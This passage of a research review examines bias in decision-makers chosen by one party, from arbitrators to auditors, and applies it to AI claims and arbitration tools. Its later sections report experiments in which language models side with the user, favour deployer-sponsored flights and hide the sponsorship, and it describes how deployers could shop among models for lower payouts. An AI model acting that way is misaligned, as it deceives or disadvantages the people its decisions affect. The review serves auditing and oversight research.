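Egan and colleagues use these numbers to estimate that the average award would rise from 53% to 61% of the claim if FINRA assigned arbitrators at random. Those eight points are worth about $60,000 on the average claim and about $19,000 on the median claim. About 4.5 of the points come from firms being better at striking and 3.5 from arbitrators' slant, which they round to 60% and 40%. Random assignment would raise large awards most, lifting the 90th percentile from 73% to 89% of the claim but the 10th percentile only from 32% to 33%.

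A customer who hires an expert can strike arbitrators as well as the firm does, but still faces a pool slanted toward firms, because arbitrators expect most customers to be uninformed. If all customers were informed, the average award would be about 60%, almost the same as under random assignment, and awards would vary much less between arbitrators.

Some reforms meant to help consumers would backfire. FINRA has considered raising arbitrators' pay, on the theory that better-paid arbitrators would try harder to be fair. In the model, doubling their pay lowers the average award by six points, or $45,000, because arbitrators then have more to gain from pleasing firms. Raising the number of strikes from four to six also lowers it by six points. Lengthening the list without adding strikes helps consumers, because firms can't remove as many of the generous arbitrators. In 2017 FINRA lengthened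 the list for public arbitrators to 15 and raised the strikes to six. In the model, these changes together lower the average award by 0.7 points.

Another simulation is more relevant to software. In it, arbitrators no longer care about future work and always give the award they think is fair, but the parties still choose them. Awards rise by only about one point, even though the average slant is 3.5 points. This is probably because arbitrators who follow their own beliefs differ more from one another, so firms gain more from striking the ones they don't want. An informed chooser can therefore keep most of its advantage even if the decision-maker isn't trying to please it.

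Industry representatives object that a more generous system would attract frivolous claims. The authors estimate that under current rules a low-merit claim is worth only about $2,150 to the person who brings it, which leaves little profit after arbitration costs. They also find that an industry-friendly system discourages good claims along with bad ones.

These dollar figures are much less certain than the finding that firms choose better. The estimate of θ comes from one rule change, made shortly before a financial crisis that may have changed the claims people brought. The results were similar when the ratio of the fee to θ was halved or raised by half. The model also has one arbitrator per case, but most of these cases had three. The 61% benchmark is the average of what arbitrators believe is fair, which may differ from what the law requires.

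### Do AI vendors face the same pressure?

Nobody has estimated this model for AI vendors, but several of its assumptions look plausible for them. Vendors, like arbitrators, earn money only from customers who choose them, and they have more at stake in each choice. An arbitrator whom a firm strikes loses about $1,200, while a vendor that loses an insurer's contract loses the income from every claim the insurer would have run through its software. In the model, a larger fee means more slant unless θ is larger too. A vendor's θ would have to come from its employees' scruples and its fear of lawsuits and regulators, and nobody has estimated its size. Employees might also slant the product without realizing it, just by adjusting it until the customer is happy.

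The assumption that only one side is informed probably holds better for software than for arbitrators. An insurer can pilot a tool on a thousand old claims before signing a contract, while a patient can't test it at all. The Resolution Simulator, the one-party version of the AI Arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced in March, lets one party run something close to a pilot by uploading the arguments for both sides.

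The American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* page lists deciding whether to arbitrate, litigate or settle among the tool's uses. A company could therefore simulate each of its disputes and agree to the AI Arbitrator only in those it expected to win. Its record there would look impressive even if the AI Arbitrator were neutral. The opponent could run the same simulation, but someone with a single dispute is less likely to know about it or think it worth paying for. The company's predictions would be imperfect, because it would have to guess the other side's arguments.

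Troutman's law firm briefing *The AI Arbitrator* emphasises the tool's opt-in rule, which gives some protection. But customers in FINRA arbitration could strike as many arbitrators as the firms could, and this didn't help them much because they didn't know how to use their strikes. A veto over an AI tool similarly does little to protect someone who can't tell which side the tool favours. It protects them even less if they consent in advance through a standard contract, and another law firm, Mayer Brown (2025), wondered whether parties would begin to write the AI Arbitrator into theirs.

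Who picks the tool matters more. According to Miller Canfield's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here*, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) provides the same software to both parties and assigns the human arbitrator, to whom they may object. This is much closer to random assignment, under which consumers do best in the model, than to FINRA's system of strikes. The remaining risk is competition between institutions. Egan and colleagues point to earlier theoretical work on corporate bankruptcy, where debtors can choose among courts, so judges who want more cases have a reason to acquire a pro-debtor reputation. An arbitration body that depends on companies to name it in their contracts is in a similar position. The AAA's protections don't apply to an insurer's own claims software, because the insurer alone chooses it.

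Vendors may also have less room to differ than arbitrators do, because many tools run on the same few underlying models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that errors in forecasting events had a correlation of 0.68 between agents running the same language model and 0.40 between agents running different ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If models also make similar mistakes when they judge disputes, a deployer has less to gain from choosing between vendors.

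However, correlation only measures whether two tools' awards rise and fall together from case to case. If one tool always awards 10% less than another, their awards are perfectly correlated, but an insurer would clearly prefer the first. Deployers can also create differences through system prompts and fine-tuning. And similar tools aren't necessarily good for claimants. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews research on the danger that systems with shared components will reject the same people everywhere.

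### How choice alone can produce a tilt

A deployer can end up with a favourable tool even if vendors don't respond to incentives. Imagine 1,000 past disputes, of which the company should win 860. Two tools each get 100 cases wrong. The first errs 50 times in each direction, so the company wins 860. The second errs 70 times in the company's favour and 30 times against it, so the company wins 900. Both tools are 90% accurate, so a buyer who compared only their accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

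Machine-learning researchers call this model multiplicity. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) describes how equally good models can differ in their individual decisions because of choices made in building them or randomness in training. Researchers usually study this hoping to do good with it. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) developed ways to search a set of equally accurate models for the fairest ones, and stressed that this search should be deliberate. A deployer could search the same set for the models that pay out least.

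To see how much this could matter, suppose the company's win rate varies among equally accurate tools by chance, following a bell curve with an average of 86% and a standard deviation of 4 points. These numbers are invented, though 86% is close to the 83% of cases that repeat-player employers won in Colvin's data. The highest of five random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A deployer who pilots five tools and keeps the most favourable can therefore expect a win rate of about

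86 + 1.16 × 4 = 90.7%

This lowers the claimants' win rate from 14% to 9.3%, so a third of the people who would have won now lose. It counts as tilt in the sense used here, because a deployer who chose on price or accuracy alone would win 86% of cases on average. The 4-point spread excludes any leaning that all the tools share, because a shared leaning would show up in the average.

A real pilot uses a limited number of cases, so the tool that looks most favourable may just have been lucky. Let *s* be the standard deviation of this luck. With five tools, the expected gain becomes

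1.16 × 4² / √(4² + s²)

If each tool decides a separate random sample of 100 cases, *s* is about 3.5 points and the gain shrinks from 4.7 points to 3.5.

| Cases per tool in the pilot | Winning tool's average result in the pilot | Its average result in later use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 95.3% | 88.3% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 89.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| Unlimited | 90.7% | 90.7% |

The deployer in the second row sees a win rate of 92.2% in the pilot but gets 89.5% afterwards. Statisticians call this drop the winner's curse. It reduces the tilt but doesn't remove it, and a large insurer has plenty of old claims to test on.

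A sensible deployer would also run all five tools on the same files, so that an unusually easy batch of cases raises every tool's score equally and doesn't affect the ranking. If the tools' decisions on the same files had a correlation of 0.7, a pilot of 100 cases would lead to a win rate of 90.2% in later use, instead of 89.5%. Similarity between tools may therefore leave the deployer with smaller differences to exploit, but it makes those differences easier to find.

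Repeated upgrades would turn the tilt into drift. Suppose that at each upgrade the deployer compares its current tool with five new ones, drawn from the same bell curve, and keeps the most favourable. With perfect pilots, it has the best of ten tools after the second upgrade, with an expected win rate of 92.2%, and the best of twenty after the fourth, with 93.5%. Each upgrade raises the expected win rate by less than the one before.

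A deployer can do this with one vendor instead of five, because each new prompt for the same model is another draw. The closest evidence on how far this can go concerns text labelling, not disputes. For *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 language models and a few reworded prompts, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. By picking a convenient model and prompt, a researcher could have obtained a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed, and a significant result in the wrong direction for 68.3% of those where the effect was real. Readers would find it almost impossible to tell such an analysis from an honest one.

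These percentages show that someone who knows what answer they want can usually find a reasonable-looking configuration that gives it. They don't show that a deployer could move its win rate very far, because changing a few labels can be enough to make a result significant. In the same study, prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in the risk of wrong conclusions, so a deployer may gain less from rewording alone than from switching models.

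### Shopping for credit ratings

Finance has long had this problem. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate them, and investors rely on the rating. Many mortgage-related products rated AAA, the top rating, collapsed in 2007 and 2008, and economists have since studied how issuers got such generous ratings.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, show how ratings can become inflated even if every agency is honest. In their model, the issuer sees several ratings and publishes only the most favourable. When an asset is simple, the agencies nearly agree, so the issuer gains little by shopping. When it is complex, honest ratings differ more and the highest is further above the truth. Growing complexity could explain why, as Skreta and Veldkamp note, the upward bias had appeared only recently, although issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s.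 By the same logic, a deployer that pilots several AI tools to find the most favourable would gain little on routine claims with clear answers, and more on claims that require judgement.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models credit rating agencies that can lie. An agency privately receives an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating, so a bad rating earns the agency nothing. If the agency rates a bad investment as good and the investment defaults, investors find out and ignore the agency from then on. The agency inflates its ratings whenever the fee exceeds the expected cost of losing its reputation. Inflation is more likely when many investors take ratings at face value and when the issuer brings the agency a lot of business.

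A second rating agency gives investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another rating to choose from. Under a wide range of assumptions, the market works less efficiently with two agencies than with one. Bolton and colleagues cite evidence that the quality of corporate bond ratings declined as the agency Fitch became a stronger competitor to its two larger rivals.

Reputation probably restrains the vendors of claims software less than it restrains rating agencies. A bond default is public and gives investors a reason to question the rating. When software undervalues an injury claim, the claimant gets less money and usually has no way of knowing that another tool would have produced a higher offer. The vendor's customers know how the tool performs, but they benefit from the low valuations. An institution like the AAA has more to lose, since it runs the process under its own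 name and needs both sides to trust it.

New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies under which issuers pay up front, whatever the rating. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, this removes the agencies' motive to inflate ratings but doesn't stop issuers from shopping for the best rating. Stopping that would also require disclosure of every rating an issuer had requested. Bolton and colleagues warn that guaranteed fees might weaken the agencies' incentive to invest in accuracy, so regulators may need to oversee their methods as well.

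A flat licence fee for a decision aid would have the same weakness. The vendor would earn nothing extra from any single decision, but the deployer could still pilot five tools and keep the one it liked best. To reveal this selection, the deployer would have to disclose every tool and configuration it tried and how often it won under each.

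## Experiments on human experts and auditors paid by one side

Experiments can show whether a company wins because its cases are better or because the decision-maker favors it, which case records can't show. Researchers randomly assign who works for whom, then give both groups the same kind of work. The main experiments so far concern pollution auditors, forensic psychologists and arbitrators rather than AI systems. A large non-experimental study of vehicle inspectors adds evidence about competition.

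### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. The regulator can strike off an auditor who files false readings, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different way of hiring auditors.

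The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

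Near the end, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported about 84% of readings as within the legal limit, but only 56% were within it in the back-checks. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking every measurement at a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably made up their numbers.

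Under the new system, the gap between audits and back-checks shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants' emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in water pollution and mostly at the dirtiest plants. Capping a few extreme readings reduces that estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of plants' readings within the limit hardly changed.

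Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The new system combined several changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other, because back-checks do little if a reputation for leniency still brings in customers, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. Two comparisons that weren't randomised give some evidence about the separate parts. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors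 who had recently had a back-check became more accurate at plants under the old system too. The experiment is strong evidence that the old arrangement produced false reports, but it doesn't show that taking payment out of the client's hands would be enough to stop them.

### Forensic experts told which side had hired them

An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, but bias among forensic psychologists seems to be largely unconscious. The psychologists' bias is therefore a better guide to how a well-meaning team could produce a tool that favors its customers.

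In some US states, courts can confine sex offenders after their sentences if experts consider them dangerous, and each side may hire its own expert. These experts often use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which gives a score out of 40. In one set of trials, prosecution experts gave offenders about 24 points on average and defence experts gave the same offenders about 18, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*. However, lawyers look for experts who will help their side, so the two groups may have scored offenders differently even before they were hired.

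To rule that out, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files. They deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. This was in effect a party-swap test on people. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a magazine account based on interviews with the researchers, the experts received free training and $400, a retired lawyer posing as counsel for one side or the other met them for 15 minutes, and only four of the 108 guessed that the case was invented.

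On the three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference in the study was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts if the scores follow a bell curve. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%.

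The experts also used the Static-99R, which relies mostly on facts such as the offender's age and past convictions and leaves less to judgement. This greater structure reduced the difference, which still went in the same direction. Gaps as large relative to the instrument's normal error appeared in 18–20% of pairs.

Experience and specialty didn't predict which experts would be biased, and some showed no bias at all. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) describes follow-up surveys in which experts knew about the problem in general but often had a "blind spot" about themselves. Public-sector experts suspected private practitioners of bias, and older experts suspected younger ones.

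The three-point gap is half the size of the gap in real trials. Lawyers' choice of experts may account for much of the rest, although a real case also involves more money and longer contact with the legal team. In the experiment, the lawyer gave each group a short pep talk, so the results can't separate the effect of being paid by one side from the effect of hearing its view. No group worked for a neutral party, so it is also unclear how much of the gap came from the prosecution experts' tilt and how much from the defence experts'.

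Even with a well-structured score like the Static-99R, experts choose which group to compare the offender with, and choosing a high-risk group makes the same score look more alarming. Chevalier and colleagues surveyed 109 evaluators about this choice. *Adversarial allegiance* (2015), a post on a forensic psychologist's blog, explains that experts who worked for prosecutors were far more likely to endorse the high-risk comparison. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises the results as evidence of allegiance, but the survey does not rule out that prosecutors simply hired people who already preferred that comparison.

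### Attempts to repeat and to cure the effect

Later experiments have given mixed results. Most of them asked participants to play an expert judging whether an accusation of sexual abuse was credible, after reading a letter from the side that had supposedly hired them. Sauerland and colleagues (2020), in *Allegiance bias in statement reliability evaluations*, found that participants favored the hiring side in all three experiments. Neither telling participants to consider both sides nor giving them three alternative scenarios removed the bias. Arbiyah and colleagues then used the same materials and letters but did not find the bias.

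The most recent study, *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), tested 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany. Otzipka and Volbert told some participants that the court had hired them, which added the neutral group that Murrie and colleagues had lacked. Everyone read the same ambiguous file and rated how likely the accusation was to be true, from 0 to 100. Among those who used the standard method, the average was 27.6 for participants working for the alleged victim's lawyer, 24.2 for the court and 21.5 for the defence. This is the order one would expect from allegiance, but across the whole sample the differences were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

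The choice of evidence did differ between the two sides. Otzipka and Volbert scored the facts each participant found most compelling, from −1 if all of them helped the defence to +1 if all helped the accuser. Participants working for the defence scored 0.19 lower than those working for the accuser's lawyer, a small gap that only just reached significance. Half the participants also used a grid to mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, but this made no significant difference.

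I would not treat the result on ratings as a failed replication. The researchers planned for at least 206 participants but couldn't find enough with the right background, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. The experiment also didn't test payment, since everyone received the same kind of small voucher whichever side they worked for. The letters argued each side's case, and participants may have been responding to the arguments.

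The result on evidence matters for how decision aids are tested. A decision aid could give the same score no matter who deploys it and still write a summary that emphasizes facts that help the deployer. A human reviewer who relies on the summary might tilt the final decision toward the deployer. A party-swap test that compares only the scores would not detect this.

### Arbitrators who know who appointed them

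In international arbitration, each side often appoints one of three arbitrators. Critics have long complained that these arbitrators favour the side that appointed them, but past awards can't show whether this is true because parties don't choose arbitrators at random. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, ran survey experiments with professional arbitrators around the world and found that they tend to favour the party that appoints them.

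Their design included a group that didn't know who had appointed them. *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2016) describes how the project randomly assigned arbitrators to either a party appointment or a blind one. Random assignment gave the two groups the same mix of prior views on average, so any systematic difference between them had to come from knowing the appointer. Hiding the appointer removes the information this favouritism depends on, and Puig considers it a promising reform that would still let the parties help choose the arbitrators.

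Blinding doesn't stop a party from appointing someone who already agrees with it. An investor can still choose an arbitrator who usually sides with investors, and the arbitrator will do so even without knowing who made the appointment. Likewise, removing an insurer's name from a system prompt wouldn't remove the bias if the insurer had chosen the model for its low payouts.

Arbitrators could not gain further appointments from an imaginary case in a survey, so the result suggests that they can lean toward the party that appoints them without expecting a reward in that case. Habits formed in paid work may still have influenced their answers. The economic account of arbitrators' slant instead attributes it to the hope of future work.

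### Vehicle inspectors with nearby rivals

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. The state fixes the price of a test, but garages can still compete by letting cars pass. Drivers who fail a test are 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and the garage may lose their repair business too. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010 to see whether competition made garages more lenient.

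After controlling for a car's mileage, age and model, and for the neighbourhood and year, each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Because 93% of cars pass anyway, that increase amounts to a little over one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

Cars in areas with many garages might differ in ways the data don't capture, so the study also examined 442 facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city or a utility. These facilities have no customers to lose, and nearby rivals didn't make them more lenient. Competition also had little effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to competition more strongly than established ones. The study was not a randomised experiment,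 but together these comparisons make a fairly good case that fear of losing customers causes some of the leniency.

Bennett and colleagues also found that competition produced significantly more leniency for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, which leaves some of its computer's self-checks incomplete. The rules let cars from model year 2000 or earlier pass with two incomplete checks and newer cars with only one, so the older cars' results are easier to manipulate.

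Competition doesn't always have this effect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research in which competition deterred corporate misconduct, partly because firms that misbehaved later lost ground in their product markets, though only if they faced competitive pressure. Thanassoulis (2022) concludes from a model that even markets with many small firms can avoid misconduct, for example if firms respond to new rivals by specialising. The effect probably depends on who is harmed. Customers harmed by misconduct can leave, but a driver whose dirty car passes an emissions test has no reason to. Likewise, an insurer has no reason to drop claims software that undervalues injuries, because the harm falls on claimants, just as the harm from exhaust falls on the people who breathe it.

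### Which of these pressures could reach software

Short's (2024) master's thesis, *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*, describes the mechanisms behind allegiance as unclear. Otzipka and Volbert mention a sense of belonging to a team, tunnel vision that favours evidence for one's own side, and financial dependence on whoever is paying. Across all the studies, the most likely influences are expected future work, identification with the hiring side and room for discretion. These influences would affect software in different ways.

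Expected future work is an incentive for a tool's vendor but not for the tool itself. The New York inspectors are a useful comparison because they earn almost entirely hourly wages and investigators have found few bribes. Earlier research found that inspectors who change jobs adopt the pass rate of their new garage, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that leniency is mainly the facility's decision. An inspector with no personal stake can therefore apply a standard shaped by the employer's commercial interest, and a model could do the same.

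These experiments show identification in people, and finding out whether a language model behaves similarly when told whom it works for would take experiments on models. But identification could also affect the software through the people who prepare it. Suppose an insurer asks 50 of its own claims staff to value old claims, and a vendor trains a model to imitate them. Some of the staff are generous and others strict, but these differences largely cancel out. If working for the insurer makes them all value claims 5% lower than they would for a neutral employer, that 5% remains in the average and the model learns it. This could happen without any of the staff noticing, as it did with the forensic experts. If the same staff also write the answers used to test the model, it will score well on accuracy because it reproduces their bias. The 5% is an invented figure, and no experiment has measured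 this effect in a decision aid.

Motives can influence a judgement more when the person making it has discretion. According to Otzipka and Volbert's review, McAuliff and Arter found that allegiance appeared mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. Likewise, builders have more to adjust in a tool that estimates damages for pain and suffering than in one that checks deadlines. Breaking a judgement into structured questions should help, as it did with the Static-99R. But someone still has to choose the questions, their weights and the comparison group, and for a decision aid that person often works for the vendor or the deployer.

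The Gujarat reforms would need adapting before anyone could use them to decide how to appoint and pay auditors of AI tools. Rerunning a decision in software is much cheaper than sending engineers back to a factory, and a regulator could do it for every case in the file. Knowing whether the decision was right is harder, because the engineers in Gujarat could measure the pollution again, but no instrument measures what an injury claim is worth. A back-check on a claims tool would have to rely on the judgement of other experts, and someone other than the deployer would have to hire them.

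## Experiments on language models told whose side they are on

Murrie and colleagues had to hire and deceive 108 forensic experts to learn how far an expert's score depends on who is paying. Researchers can run the same experiment on a language model by changing a few words, and they can repeat one case hundreds of times because no memory is kept between runs. The experiments in this section change only the model's input, not its weights. Few of them involve deciding a dispute, and none tests a tool that an arbitrator or insurer actually uses.

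### Exchanging "me" and "them"

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 disputes between two people over matters such as an overhanging tree, a loan or the custody of a child. For each dispute, the model read both sides' accounts of the same facts. One account was labelled "my side" and the other "their side", and the model had to answer in one word whether it sided with the user or with the other person. This was a party-swap test, in which only the labels and the order of the accounts changed, giving 240 prompts.

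A language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce next, so the researchers could measure how strongly it leaned as well as which way. For each party they calculated

log-odds = ln(probability of siding with the party / probability of siding with the opponent)

and then subtracted a party's log-odds as "them" from its log-odds as "me". A model that judged only the content would score zero. The average shift was 16.10 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 9.34 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

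If GPT-4.1 would be undecided about a dispute without the labels, and the labels push equally hard in both directions, a log-odds shift of 9.34 means a party would win about 99% of the time as the user and 1% as the opponent. In a lopsided dispute, the same shift might barely change the outcome. A party with log-odds of 10 without the labels would win more than 99% of the time either way. The averages therefore show a strong pull toward the user but not how many verdicts it changed. Qwen leaned toward the user in all 60 disputes, whereas GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them.

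Telling the models to be fair did not work well. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 under every instruction Christian and Mazor tried. GPT-4.1's shift fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 when they told it to ignore which party was the user or to answer as if it didn't know. When they told it not to be sycophantic, its shift became −5.94, which means it favoured the other person.

Christian and Mazor also gave each model its own answer to a blinded version of the dispute, in which the parties had names like "Person D" and "Person Q". Both models usually adopted the blinded answer, and the bias shrank a lot. But GPT-4.1 adopted it 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't, so some bias remained. They call this "knowing sycophancy", which may be too strong, since a model that can still see the labels may simply be reacting to them again. Removing the labels is safer than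 asking the model to disregard them, because a tool can't react to labels it never receives.

An average can also hide errors in individual cases. In a separate test on decisions such as loans and promotions, Christian and Mazor asked GPT-4.1 to decide as if it didn't know the person's race or gender. The average gaps between groups partly closed, but the typical distance between its answers and those it gave when race and gender were actually withheld grew from 3.85 to 9.24.

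This experiment is the closest in this section to adjudication, because the model is given both sides' arguments and picks a winner. Its results are most informative about tools whose user is a party to the dispute, such as an insurance claims handler who calls the insurer's position "ours". They are less informative about tools for neutral arbitrators, who have no side to call "mine".

### Do newer models do the same?

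Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 are well behind current models. Nobody seems to have rerun the 60 disputes on newer models, but several 2026 studies used similar methods on other material.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Seven models first commented on each post as a third party's story, then received the same post as the user's own message. GPT-5 withheld 40.6% of its critical judgments when the post came from the user, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7%. Shifts in the opposite direction were rare. Only the third-party version included a request for comments on the narrator's actions, which may explain some of the difference. The models also read only one side of each conflict.

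In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) asked models the same question with an added sentence in which the user suggested either an answer or its opposite. They then compared how often the model gave that answer in each case. On moral judgments about Reddit conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answer about 1.3 times as often when the user suggested it as when the user suggested the opposite, and Mistral Large 3 gave it about 3.3 times as often. On a set of contested yes-or-no questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned slightly against the user's suggestion.

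Simply telling models not to be sycophantic was again unreliable, and in some models it made the problem worse. Bhalla and Gligorić got much better results by giving the model ten worked examples in which it considered what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought the effect close to zero in most models, though it pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 further against the user.

How users express a view also affects how often models mirror it. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports tests of 13 models on 38 topics. The median model mirrored the user's side on 50.0% of topics when the user asked for its opinion and on 78.9% when the user argued a case. The rate rose from 21.1% to 86.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 23.7% to 36.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. In a dispute, someone is always arguing a case, so tests in which users only ask for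 opinions may understate how often models take the user's side.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made the widest comparison. They sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend toward more sycophancy over time. The requests were about decisions such as how to invest money, not disputes.

Sycophancy therefore persists in recent models, but its degree varies greatly between them, and some side against the user instead. A deployer who pilots several models can thus choose between them based partly on how far each one sides with its user.

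### The user and the deployer can want different things

The experiments so far measure whether a model sides with its user, the person typing, who is often not the deployer. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) study AI agents that represent one party while talking to another, for example in a negotiation with a vendor. They count it as a failure if the agent reveals the secrets of the party it represents or gives in to pressure from the other side. This loyalty is a virtue in a negotiator, but the same underlying model may also be used to adjudicate, where loyalty to one party is a defect.

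The two kinds of bias can reinforce or oppose each other, depending on who uses the tool and who configures it.

| Who uses the tool | Who writes its instructions | User-serving bias favours | Deployer-serving bias favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The insurer's claims handler | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer |
| A claimant, through the insurer's chatbot | The insurer | The claimant | The insurer |
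| A neutral arbitrator | One of the parties | The arbitrator's own view | The party that wrote them |
| A neutral arbitrator | An arbitration body | The arbitrator's own view | The body's regular customers, if anyone |

When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it sided against the user. If an insurer's claims chatbot reacted the same way, the insurer could use that instruction to lower its payouts. An auditor who read the instruction would probably approve of it because it sounds fair.

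The fourth arrangement resembles the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, where the human arbitrator comments on the software's analysis before the software drafts the award. A sycophantic model might give those comments too much weight. This wouldn't systematically help either party, but it would make the software a weaker check on an arbitrator's hasty first impression.

### A system prompt that favours the deployer

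Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what happens when the deployer and the user want different things. In the system prompt, they asked the model to act as a booking assistant for a travel site that earned commission from certain airlines, and to give those airlines priority. When a user asked for help choosing a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored flight or a similar one that cost roughly half as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline couldn't explain the results.

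Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Among the leading models, the rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Two other wordings of the system prompt made no significant difference. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

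Wu and colleagues argue that their results show how each model weighs the two interests by default, not just obedience to the deployer, because their prompt encouraged models to favour sponsors without requiring it. The differences between models support this. So does a further test in which they told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Most models then recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended more in nearly every condition, often above 90%, which obedience can't explain.

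A model may favour its deployer because it was instructed to or out of something like loyalty. The difference matters little to the person who loses out, but it matters more to an auditor. An auditor can find an instruction by reading the system prompt, but the prompt won't reveal a bias that the model shows without being asked.

Wu and colleagues found no false statements by the models about the price, duration or stops of either flight. But when a user had asked to book a particular airline and the model brought up a sponsored alternative, it failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the models least likely to recommend the sponsored flight, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. A draft award could similarly get every fact right without disclosing that one party had influenced the model's instructions.

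### A replication, and a prompt that removed the effect

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight experiment on twelve models, ten of them open models that Wu and colleagues had not tested. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and two older OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time. They then added a short request to the user's message, asking the model to list the flights in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rate fell to 1.0% for the open models and to zero for the OpenAI models.

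This remedy is more limited than it appears. Besides asking for neutrality, the request tells the model to choose by price, and the sponsored flight always costs more. When the user instead asked them to act as an independent travel adviser, the open models still chose the sponsored flight 20.1% of the time. Most disputes have no criterion as simple as price. The person at risk may also be unable to prompt the model. For example, a claimant whose insurer scores the claim internally never uses the software.

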